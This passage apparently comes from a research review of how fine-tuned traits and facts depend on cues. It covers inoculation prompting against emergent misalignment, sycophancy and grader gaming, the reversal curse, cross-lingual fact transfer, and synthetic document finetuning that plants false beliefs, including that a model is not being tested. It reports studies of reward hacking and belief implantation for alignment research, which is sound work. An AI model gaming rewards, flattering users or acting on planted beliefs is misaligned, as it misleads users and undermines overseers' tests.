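In the three datasets that produce emergent misalignment, the wanted trait was the narrow behaviour the data teaches, such as writing insecure code, and the unwanted trait was broad misalignment. Irrelevant prompts had a moderate effect. With bad medical advice, one prompt that cast the model as a chess player reduced misalignment but left the bad advice as common as before. For insecure code and for gaming a grader, just training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant" made misalignment substantially lower than when the two prompts matched. These experiments trained the narrow behaviour directly, while misalignment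 was only a downstream effect, so they don't establish that misalignment depends more on its cue than narrow habits do.

The remaining two datasets are less informative. Training on code that passes only the visible test produced no statistically significant misalignment, so there was nothing to suppress. With the forum replies, irrelevant sentences, inoculation prompts and rephrased prompts all lowered toxicity compared with training without an added line. Training also reduced persuasiveness, whereas in the original paper it had increased it.

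Riché and Warncke also came close to pairing a style directly with a value when they added source citations to the bad medical advice and the forum replies. Inoculation then reduced misalignment and toxicity but made citations more common, so only the style spread. However, the two traits may not be independent, since a misaligned or abusive answer is probably less likely to cite anything, and the cue described only the unwanted trait.

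Riché and Warncke tested how much inoculation depends on the exact sentence by replacing the single prompt with thousands of rewordings. A model can quite easily tie a trait to one repeated sentence, but the rewordings had only their meaning in common. With French and playfulness, the rewordings restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness. In most of the other datasets they brought back the unwanted trait as well, and for insecure code and gaming a grader they removed most of the protection against misalignment. For both styles and misalignment, inoculation had worked partly by tying everything in the replies to one fixed string.

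The experiments used fairly weak models and a single training run for each point, so small differences between prompts may be due to chance. Some of the inoculation prompts for the misalignment datasets also asked for exactly the behaviour in the data. A model that obeys such a prompt has almost nothing left to learn, so the absence of misalignment afterwards is weak evidence about whether misalignment learned under the prompt would leak beyond it.

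### Accidental cues in released models

The cues so far were sentences that experimenters chose. Commercial training sets contain unintended cues, because developers build these sets from many smaller datasets, each with its own typical wording and layout. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray and colleagues show that this wording and layout can determine which style or format a model uses.

An automated search tool wrote prompts, scored the answers for a given fault and concentrated on the kinds of prompt that produced it. It found odd cases in models released in late 2025. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. GPT-5.1 turned a series of ordinary sentences about what to do in different weather ("If it's sunny, go for a walk") into a Python program. The faults generally recurred in tens of percent of answers when the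 prompts were reworded. Because the tool looks for failures, its results do not show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

The training data for those models is not public, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, whose training data is available. Formal vocabulary had become a cue for code in Tülu 3, which sometimes answered elaborately worded questions about language with code. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

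In another dataset, of maths problems, 23% of the prompts contain mathematical typesetting commands, against 0.07% in the other maths datasets, and 65% of the answers call a Python algebra package. Tülu 3 cannot run that package, so it tends to make up the output. Adding typesetting commands to other maths problems, without changing the problems' meaning, increased calls to the package by half and reduced accuracy. Later reinforcement learning on maths, which rewards correct answers, did not remove this behaviour.

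Answer length also depended on layout. In some of Tülu 3's training data, the model has to extract information from a passage and reply with a word such as "Yes" or "No". Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the same layout without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often dropping the reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. A Qwen model that had not trained on this data hardly changed.

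These formats appear on tasks far from the dataset that taught them, but they remain at least partly tied to a cue. The regression account leads us to expect this, because a mixture of 940,000 prompts contains many examples without any given quirk of wording, and these act as clean data. But Tülu 3 also called the algebra package on plain problems, which isn't surprising because most of the prompts that taught it to do so had no typesetting commands.

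A trait closer to a disposition can also become tied to the form of a prompt, much as brevity became tied to a layout. About 250 training examples taught Tülu 3 to reject false claims in questions such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, because its readiness to contradict users had become tied to the form of the question. Murray and colleagues trained further models on different amounts of this data. Wrongful denials became rarer when they either removed the questions with false premises or added true ones with proper answers.

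### Styles and values under the same method

The best available comparison between styles and values comes from the six pairs of traits that Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained. Each of the six unwanted traits had a wanted partner that appeared in every reply, and the inoculation prompt named only the unwanted one. The scores below come from a standard assistant prompt. To put them on a common scale, each is the rise above the untrained model after inoculated training, as a share of the rise after the same training without inoculation. (This is not the leakage ratio, since it leaves out the score with the cue.)

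| Model | Trait named by the cue | Share remaining | Trait not named by the cue | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | Capitals | 8% | French | over 100% |
| Llama, 8B | Poetic style | 15% | Statements of confidence | 80% |
| Mistral, 24B | Sycophancy | 47% | Self-introduction | 94% |
| Qwen, 7B | Dangerous sports advice | 64% | Historical background | 91% |
| Llama, 70B | Dangerous medical advice | 70% | Conditional advice | 91% |
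| OLMo, 32B | Harmful financial advice | 84% | Technical terms | 96% |

The traits that the cue did not name are nearly all matters of style or format. At least 80% of each survived the removal of the cue, and French was more common with inoculation than without. By contrast, only 8% of the capitals and 15% of the poetic style survived. The Llama row is especially informative because poetic style and statements of confidence came from the same replies, in the same model, under the same cue. The most obvious difference between them is that the cue asked for poetry but not for confidence.

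Among the traits that the cue named, the two styles leaked much less than the four value-like traits. This is the clearest sign so far that values leak more, but the differences in model and test questions that made the uncued scores in the previous section hard to compare apply here too. An untrained model will also readily write in capitals when asked, whereas a model with safety training will probably hold back when asked for dangerous medical advice. By the equation of Wichers and colleagues, training therefore has much more to teach in the medical case, so more can leak even if the leakage ratio is the same.

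Contrasting data removes most of the gap. Stratified inoculation prompting, as Dymkiewicz and colleagues call the method in the previous section, takes the cue off the clean examples, gives them varied prompts and repeats them. They argue that a single prompt on every example doesn't specify where each trait should stop. With their method, the share of each trait remaining under the standard prompt was at most 11% for all six unwanted traits, and zero or below for capitals, sycophancy and medical advice. Harmful advice still leaked more than the styles under less ordinary prompts, such as those that copied the cue's form.

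Stratified training can also tie a style closely to its cue. The trained Qwen model scored 90.6 out of 100 for capitals under the exact sentence from training, but only 14.0 when other sentences asked for capitals. However, poetic style leaked more with stratified training than with ordinary inoculation when the clean examples all had the same standard assistant prompt instead of varied ones.

Value-like traits also differ in how well they can be contained. Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with a new token, first trained to name the unwanted trait, and included clean examples as in stratified inoculation. They tested models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. The token limited the spread of reckless sports and financial advice about as well as an English instruction did. It also reduced a score for gaming a metric from 78.4 to 15.4 in a Qwen model. But it failed on sycophancy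 and harassment. When the token was absent from the prompt, the Qwen model still confirmed users' wrong answers 27.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% after training without inoculation, and the harassment score fell only from 24.7 to 20.2. In an OLMo model, both scores were higher after training with the token than after training without inoculation. Africa and Holmes found more leakage where fine-tuning had moved the model's ordinary behaviour further towards the trait.

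Style leakage ranges from none to almost complete, and the same style can fall near either end depending on whether the cue describes it, how closely the test prompt resembles the cue, and whether the data includes clean examples. That range is wider than the gap between the styles and the values in the table, so an experiment that compares one style with one value is weak evidence about how styles and values differ in general unless it matches them on all three factors.

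## Facts that stay in the form in which they were taught

An implanted fact affects a model's answers only when its subject comes up, and after fine-tuning, the model still fails to recall the fact for many questions on that subject. It may answer correctly when a question follows the word order of the training text but fail when the order is reversed, or answer correctly in English but fail in Persian. The form of the training text acts much like a cue, even though nobody put one there on purpose.

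### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people. In one set of 30 facts, the description always came before the name ("The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne"), and in another set the name came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order.

When a new question followed the training order, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time for description-first facts. For name-first facts, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time, since descriptions are harder to reproduce word for word. When the question reversed the order, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%. For the name-first facts, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the dataset, so it had not learned even a weak version of the reverse. Larger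 models, more data and a third set of facts that appeared in both orders made no difference.

Real facts show a similar gap. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4's training data is not public, but most text about her probably mentions him first.

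Swapping the two names in a sentence does not always give a valid reversal (*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, 2026). A reversal has to use the inverse relation, so "is the mother of" becomes "is the child of".

The training objective explains why the reverse is not automatic. Training on a name-first sentence raises

log p(name) + log p(description | name).

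The reverse question calls for p(name | description), which is in neither term. By Bayes' rule,

p(name | description) = p(description | name) × p(name) ÷ p(description),

so the information is there in principle, but nothing in training makes the network do this calculation. Training with a cue has the same asymmetry, and in a name-first sentence the name is the cue for the description.

### The same facts in the prompt

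A model can easily identify who composed the piece when the sentence about Hawthorne is in its prompt, so the failure is not one of logic. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model uses information in its input without any change to its weights.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with placing the whole dataset in its prompt. On the invented celebrities, the model answered reversed questions correctly almost every time from the prompt and almost never after fine-tuning. The test offered four names, so guessing would have scored about 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it had learned to always prefer names that came at the end of training sentences, regardless of the question.

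Reversal did sometimes succeed after fine-tuning on another dataset, which described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with invented words in place of the real ones. The fine-tuned model reversed facts more often than chance, though less often than with the articles in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model could infer the reversed facts from other facts in the dataset. For example, a model that has read "birds include eagles" may work out that eagles are birds because another article mentions their wings.

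In-context learning didn't always beat fine-tuning by so much. Its scores on the celebrity facts fell when the experimenters replaced the names with nonsense words, and a smaller Gemini model made some kinds of inference better after fine-tuning than when the information was in its prompt.

### What varied wordings can and cannot do

Berglund and colleagues trained a model on 30 wordings of each fact, which was enough for it to answer questions it had never seen. But all 30 wordings kept the same order, and the fact stayed tied to that order. Riché and Warncke's rewordings of inoculation prompts had a similar effect on styles and misalignment. Varying a feature of the training text weakens a trait's tie to that feature but not its ties to features that stay the same.

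If models fail on reversed questions because training always states the facts in one order, varying that order should help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and performance on reversals improved greatly. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences from the training set, then added these to the fine-tuning data. This raised accuracy on reversed celebrity facts close to the level models reach when the facts are in the prompt. On the animal categories, it also improved answers to rephrased questions that kept the original order, so rewording alone had been a partial obstacle.

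The rewordings helped more as separate training examples than together in one document. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that once a document has stated a fact, a restatement is easy to predict and teaches the model little. Tan and colleagues explain inoculation the same way.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) investigated which part of these remedies makes them effective in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They used masked training, which hides some of the words in a sentence and has the network fill them in from the words on both sides. When the hidden word is the name in a name-first sentence, the network has to predict the name from the description, which amounts to answering the reversed question. The table gives the accuracy on reversed questions.

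| Dataset | Masked language model | Next-word model with masked training | Same methods, never hiding the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Neither method worked at all without practice at predicting the name. Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the network's internal states for a fact and its reverse. The two states were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably tell a fact paired with its reverse from a fact paired with another fact. The model seems to store a fact and its reverse as separate entries, although the classifier might have missed a more complicated link.

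In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversals from nearly zero to 50% by changing its fine-tuning data, without hiding words or reversing text. They argue that the reversal curse is not an inherent limit of next-word models.

### The binding account

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that a network stores one fact as two entries because it fails to join different representations of the same thing. A person who reads about the host of the 2024 Olympics and about the centre of the French Revolution connects both to Paris, but a language model may not do so reliably.

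They first trained small networks on facts in which a single symbol stood for each person. The training data gave many facts in both directions, and the networks had to reverse others that it gave in only one. The networks did this well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 (the score is 1 when the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 when it always ranks second). When each person instead had a two-word name, as people do in text, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

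Wang and Sun propose two causes. The first is inconsistency: the network recognises a name in its lower layers and predicts a name in its upper layers, and nothing forces the two representations of one person to match. The second is entanglement, in which learning about one person disturbs what the network has stored about another. Suppose that the names of two people, a and b, produce patterns of internal activity α and β. One training step then changes the representation of a by

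Δa = −η‖α‖² (∂L/∂a) − η(α·β) (∂L/∂b),

where L is the training loss and η is the step size. The first term is the change that a needs. The second is a change meant for b, and its size depends on how much the two patterns overlap. If the names have nothing in common, α·β is zero and the second term disappears. Two people called Smith will interfere with each other.

To test this, Wang and Sun built a network that predicts the internal representation of the next person rather than the words of that person's name. It could reverse facts, but it did so less well as more people shared each first name or surname. When 20 people shared each one, some deeper versions failed almost completely. Adding a memory layer that kept people's representations separate recovered much of the lost performance. These designs relied on knowing in advance where in the network the representations would form, so they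 are more useful as evidence for the diagnosis than as a remedy for large models.

### Recovering facts by reasoning

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested whether this can recover facts that a fine-tuned model can otherwise use only in the form in which they were taught. They taught Gemini 2.5 Flash new facts, then used reinforcement learning to train it to search its memory in writing.

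The trained model could combine two facts from different documents about as well as a model with every document in its prompt. It also did well on reversals when it could work out the answer from other facts. The habit carried over to a second set of facts that was not used in the reinforcement learning. By contrast, adding rephrasings and inferences to the training data helped only with the rephrased facts.

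Reversals remained difficult when the model had no other route to the answer. On the invented celebrities, ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model did better, but still much worse than in-context learning. In one successful case, it had to name a free-diver who had swum with the Kraken. It listed celebrities one by one, recalled what each was known for, and rejected an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist before reaching the right answer.

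This is a crude version of the calculation in Bayes' rule. The model draws a name from p(name) and then checks it against p(description | name), the direction it learned. The method fails if the right name never comes up, so the experimenters had trained the model to produce random names from the list. It also fails when the model misremembers a description, which it often did.

The fact still depends on its cue when the model reasons, because the model writes out the cue in its reasoning and the fact can then follow in the trained order. If a test allows reasoning, a trait can therefore appear on prompts without the cue even though it still depends on the cue.

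### Facts in another language

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) contrasts language models with bilingual people, who recall something best in the language in which they learned it but can usually recall it in their other language too. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and Malkin, 2025) tested eight models on facts that had a Wikipedia article in one language but not in eleven others. All eight had trouble answering in the other languages, even when they could answer well in the original one.

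Wikipedia is only a rough guide to what a model was trained on in each language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled the training text directly. They took a small model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text, after deleting every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. They then tested the model on these facts by having it choose among five similar answers.

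Of the facts that this model got right in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian. A model trained on the full Persian text got 59.7%, and the original English model, which had seen no Persian, got 27.5%. If we treat 27.5% as the rate of lucky guesses, only about 17% of the facts transferred from English to Persian, since 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.275 is about 0.40. The true share may be somewhat higher, because some of the correct English answers were guesses too. Deleting a similar amount of Persian text at random did not lower accuracy, so the drop came from the missing facts.

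Facts about subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text hardly transferred to Persian, while accuracy reached 46% to 51% for subjects that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times. A subject that appears a million times also appears in many different wordings, so the higher accuracy could come from repetition, varied wording or both. The model had only 572 million parameters, and Persian uses a different script from English, which probably made the task harder.

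In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), which used artificial languages, models with perfect recall in the language of training scored anywhere from 40% to 100% in another language. Transfer was poor when the language of a text was easy to recognise and helped to predict its content. This suggests that when two languages carry different facts, training favours storing those facts separately, because attending to the language improves prediction. Much the same conditions that limit transfer here also help a model to tie a trait to a cue.

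Prompting a model to go through other languages before it answers can recover some of these facts. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports gains of up to 21% on the test by Goldman and colleagues. As with reasoning about celebrities, the extra text probably restores some of the form in which the model learned the fact. Sometimes a model recalls a fact when asked in another language but still states it in its original form. *PolyFact* (2026) describes models that gave the right answer in English to questions in other languages that use the Latin alphabet. A strict scorer would mark these answers as failures to recall the fact.

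### Inferences that no document states

Some results seem to contradict this. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, reviews cases in which a model reaches a conclusion that requires reasoning, but none of the reasoning appears in its prompt or reply. For example, a model can name the winner of the literature Nobel in the year of Taylor Swift's birth without first writing down the year. Evans notes that recent models combine facts like this much better than GPT-3 did, but he still lists the reversal curse as a fundamental limitation.

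Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places identified only by number. The training data placed "City 50337", for instance, 16,900 km from Sydney. It included only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so no single distance gave the answer. When asked which city the number stood for, the model named the right one, Paris, 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the country and its food.

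Fine-tuning beat in-context learning here, as the same model essentially failed when given up to 200 of the distances in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite, probably because the tasks differ. Reversing a sentence in the prompt requires finding one statement and turning it round, while locating a city requires combining thousands of noisy measurements. The network already represents Paris and its distances from other places, so linking the number to Paris makes all the measurements easier to predict at once.

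A second experiment comes closer to a reversal. The model trained on the inputs and outputs of simple functions with random names, always with the input first, and could then recover an input from an output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse did not apply because the functions were simple rules rather than arbitrary links between new names, and because the model had learned how to invert functions before fine-tuning. The model could also state which random name belonged to a given function, although fine-tuning had never required it to produce the name. The results of Coda-Forno and colleagues do not easily explain this ability.

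These inferences were unreliable. GPT-3.5 struggled with more complicated functions, and when the training data gave the functions no names, it identified them poorly, though better than chance. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, attribute both correct and false inferences to the same tendency to associate concepts, whether or not they are related. A correct inference is therefore weak evidence that the model has followed the logic.

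Treutlein and colleagues also used the same system prompt in training and testing. Training on distances affected answers about food, which is impressive evidence that the effects of training spread across topics, but the results do not measure whether those effects persist when that prompt is absent.

### Wording as a cue

A model tends to produce a fine-tuned fact when the question contains what came before the answer in training. It can also reach the answer through related facts, a rule it has already learned, or reasoning that writes out the missing name. It fails most completely when the only link between question and answer is arbitrary and appeared in training in just one direction. Repetition and varied wording help, but only with the features that vary.

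If we count the training order as a cue, the leakage ratio for the description-first facts is 0.1 ÷ 96.7, or about 0.001. That is as low as the ratio for any style, and it took no clean examples to keep the facts tied to that order. The comparison isn't exact, because removing a system prompt leaves the question and its answer unchanged, while reversing a question changes what the model has to produce. A fair test of whether a fact leaks past a label has to remove the label and keep the wording of the questions the same. Otherwise, a failure caused by the wording will look like evidence that the fact doesn't leak.

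A tag shared by every training document is enough to trigger a style such as writing in capitals, but it can't identify which of 30 composers wrote *Abyssal Melodies*. Recall of that fact has to depend at least partly on the names in the text, which are present with or without the tag. On the regression account, we should therefore expect facts learned under a shared tag to leak readily into prompts without it, even though models often fail to recall them when the word order changes. Synthetic document finetuning, which implants a belief through many varied documents that treat it as true, should increase this leakage because the variety makes the belief less dependent on any one wording.

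## Beliefs that spread past labels and tags

Synthetic document finetuning lets us check whether facts learned under a shared tag spread beyond it, because the usual recipe tags every document. Researchers use the method to give a model a false belief, for example that nobody is testing it, and then study what it does. Here, a model "believes" a claim if it behaves as though the claim were true.

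### How synthetic document finetuning works

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

For each claim, the experimenters started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true. A language model listed kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then planned, wrote and revised specific documents of each kind. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, for roughly $80. The experimenters put the same short tag at the start of every document, added 40,000 ordinary web pages without the tag, and trained the model on the mixture. They did not score the model on predicting the tag, so it learned to predict only the text after it, as with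 the cues in the chat datasets.

The previous section suggested that varied documents would make a belief less dependent on any one wording. Slocum and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing the number of different prompts used to generate them. Variety made little difference when they asked about the claim directly, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in related tasks. Although the documents were all in English, belief was just as strong when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Facts transferred poorly between languages in the English and Persian model, which had far fewer parameters and no set of documents written around each fact.

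Making the documents consistent with each other and stating the claim plainly mattered more than making them realistic. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, offers some evidence on why consistent falsehoods are easy to teach. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared with one right and one wrong solution. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right ones 59.0% of the probability, where 50% means no preference. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent rule, no model preferred the right ones. The models did slightly prefer the right solutions over those from a different false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation. Training on text does not by itself favour the truth, and a model trained on 40,000 documents that agree with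 each other has little basis for rejecting what they say.

### Three measures of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues measure the depth of a belief by its generality, its robustness and its internal representation. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly. A model that believes the cake claim should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven, and should allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.

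Robustness is whether the belief survives a challenge. The experimenters told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. To study internal representation, they trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity, and applied these classifiers to the implanted claims.

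A model that had only read a persuasive system prompt also used the claims in indirect tasks, but it often abandoned them when challenged, while the fine-tuned models mostly kept them. Longer reasoning made almost no difference, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The results depended on how plausible the claim was initially.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the belief survive challenges? | Could a strict classifier detect it? |
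|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly | No |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

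The strict classifier came from a separate test on a smaller Llama model, into which the experimenters had implanted 20 true facts and 20 false ones. It could use any consistent difference between true and false claims, so detecting a false claim does not prove that the model disbelieved it. For example, the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the classifier may have picked up on that.

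Belief in blatant errors was inconsistent. The model trained on the gravity claim used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text containing that law, it correctly identified the law as false. The scores for recent events require caution for a different reason. The experimenters chose surprising real events, so the untrained model already tended to prefer the false version.

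### Belief and the urge to mention it

None of these tests used the tag. A belief that the model had seen only in tagged documents appeared in ordinary conversation, which is leakage, and in code and estimates, which is breadth. A leakage ratio would also require the rate at which the belief appears with the tag present. However, models trained without the tag or the web pages believed the claims about as strongly as models trained with both, so the tag evidently did little to limit the belief.

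The tag was meant to keep the model from bringing up the synthetic documents' subject unprompted, as a model trained on those documents alone tends to do. One set of documents described a unanimous vote in favour of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The resulting model might cite Relyvrio when asked how regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases, or even when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Adding web pages to the training data made such mentions rarer, and adding the tag reduced them further, though they remained somewhat more common than in the untrained model.

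A model's tendency to mention a claim is not a sign that it doubts the claim. When the experimenters asked models what false information they had recently been trained on, some named the right subject, but they did so about as often when the question called the information true. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow subject also creates strong biases inside the network that reveal the subject. Slocum and colleagues detected these biases even while a model was processing unrelated web pages.

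The belief and the tendency to mention it are therefore separate traits. The model learned both from the same documents under the same tag, but only the belief leaked almost completely. The regression account can explain this difference. The web pages are clean data for the tendency to mention Relyvrio, because they have no tag and hardly ever mention the drug. Clean data for the belief would be untagged documents that give the true history of the drug's approval, and the experimenters did not add any.

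Some researchers who use the method to test models' behaviour found that a model could state the implanted fact when asked but didn't use it during the test. A test that relies on the model to mention a fact unprompted can therefore miss a belief that has leaked. The researchers stopped using the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages too. Putting the test's own prompt at the start of the training documents helped most, but it made some models much worse at ordinary chat.

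### Warnings that a text is false

The document tag has no meaning, but even labels that plainly called the text false did little to keep models from believing it. Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, trained models on documents whose claims were flagged as false. Belief in the claims rose from 2.5% before training to 88.6% after it, compared with 92.4% when the documents had no flags, so the flags prevented only about 4% of the increase. Adding corrections helped somewhat, but putting the negation inside the sentence, as in "cakes do not bake at 450°F", worked.

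The problem extends to conduct. Mayne and colleagues found that transcripts of bad behaviour can teach a model that behaviour even when they are flagged. Documents can also change conduct without demonstrating it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments with documents that only discussed a tendency in Claude to game its training rewards. Depending on the documents, the trained model gamed its rewards more often or less often.

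Slocum and colleagues had tried several warnings. One said that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, one called it a fake from "Makebelievistan", and a longer one listed which parts were untrue. All of them weakened the model's belief in blatant errors but had little or no effect on more plausible claims. The model could easily recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked to judge them, but it still learned their content.

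One label did work when the experimenters trained a model on conversations instead of documents. The system prompt in these conversations set out the false account, called it false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed this prompt, the model did not believe the claims. The same instruction at the head of ordinary documents blocked belief in blatant errors but only reduced belief in other claims.

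### Putting the fact itself in the prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a single model that would believe any fact supplied in its prompt. For each of many false claims, they put the claim inside a tag in the system prompt and followed it with a document that treated the claim as true. They then tested the model on claims it had never seen and measured the belief rate, which is the share of answers that act on the claim without citing the prompt as its source.

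On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 in the original 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and to 0.86 after training on 10,000. Adding more documents about each claim helped much less. In a smaller experiment with 40 claims, going from 100 to 500 documents per claim raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32. The model seems to learn a general rule that whatever is inside the tag is true, and it needs many different claims to learn it.

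A rule like this can also leak, so that the model shows the belief without the tag. A model trained on the documents alone scored at best 0.57 for belief with the tag and 0.56 for leakage without it. At higher learning rates, the leakage score rose to 0.67 and 0.77. To reduce the leakage, Sutradhar and Roger added clean data (ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact, all answered by the original model). Chat examples of every kind made up only 5.6% of their main training set. In the runs they used to choose a learning rate, belief without the tag stayed at its original level at the lowest rate but rose at both higher rates.

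The resulting beliefs were shallower than those from ordinary synthetic document finetuning. After a user contradicted it twice, the model still held to the claim in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on a single claim held to it more often. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model acted on the claims about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of answers, so much of its apparent belief may be obedience to the prompt.

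The method did less damage to the model's general ability to tell real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger used untagged prompts to ask about invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River.

| Model | Average probability that an invented thing is real |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.008 |
| Trained on many claims, each in its prompt | 0.116 |
| Trained on one claim in the ordinary way | 0.343 |

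All three models remained equally confident that real things were real. Training on a single false claim had therefore made the model more credulous about unrelated subjects, and supplying the claims in the prompt prevented most of this effect.

Some credulity did leak past the tag, and the model apparently became less sceptical of its whole system prompt. Sutradhar and Roger had the model read a false statement in its system prompt, then used a technique that translates a network's internal activity into words. They counted how many of the top ten words were ones such as "false" or "wrong". Training reduced the average count from 1.46 to almost 0 when the statement was inside the tag, and from 1.74 to about 0.33 when it was outside. The leakage ratio is about 0.97, though this is an overestimate if the count inside the tag would have fallen further without the limit at zero.

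### Why a warning fails where a supplied fact succeeds

Training on a labelled document changes the weights to make log p(document | label) higher. Before training, the help that a label gives in predicting the document is

log p(document | label) − log p(document).

If the label already states that cakes bake at 450°F, the model gives 450 a high probability before it reaches that number in the document, so training changes little, as in Tan and colleagues' account of inoculation prompting. A general warning that the document is false is the same in every document and doesn't make 450 easier to predict, so training must make 450 more probable whenever cakes and ovens come up. But a negation inside the sentence is part of the text that the model learns to predict, so the model learns the negated statement.

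The same reasoning may explain why warnings weaken belief in blatant errors. An ordinary document is very unlikely to state an inverse cube law of gravity, but a document known to be false is much more likely to. Either kind of document could plausibly report a committee's unanimous vote for a drug, so a warning does little to weaken belief in it.

The table compares this explanation with the results.

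| Label during training | Does it help to predict the claim before training? | Belief once the label is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless document tag | No | Strong |
| General warning | Hardly, except for blatant errors | Strong, except for blatant errors |
| Warning that lists the false parts | Probably | Strong, except for blatant errors |
| False account and an instruction to pretend, in documents | Yes | Reduced |
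| False account and an instruction to pretend, in conversations | Yes | None |
| The claim itself in a prompt tag, with clean examples | Yes | No increase at a low learning rate |

The third row does not fit well. A warning that lists the false claims gives the model much of the content in advance, so it should have protected against belief. Perhaps the document was still improbable to the model because it defended claims that its own heading had just denied. Measuring the probability of the documents under each label before training would test this, much as Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation prompts.

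Slocum and colleagues offer a different explanation for why the instruction to pretend worked. They suggest that when a model is playing a role, training changes whatever part of the network handles role-play and leaves its usual truthful character unchanged. This would help explain why the instruction worked better in conversations, where the model has a character to play, than in documents. But the system prompt also contained the whole false account, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of playing a role from the effect of being given the account in advance.

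How well a label predicts the content before training is also only a partial explanation, because a label can become predictive during training. Every tagged document about cakes gives 450°F, so the model could in principle have learned to expect 450°F after the tag and 350°F elsewhere. But it could fit the data without learning that distinction. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiment, by contrast, the clean examples pushed the model to behave differently without the tag.

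### Tags that mark a reliable source

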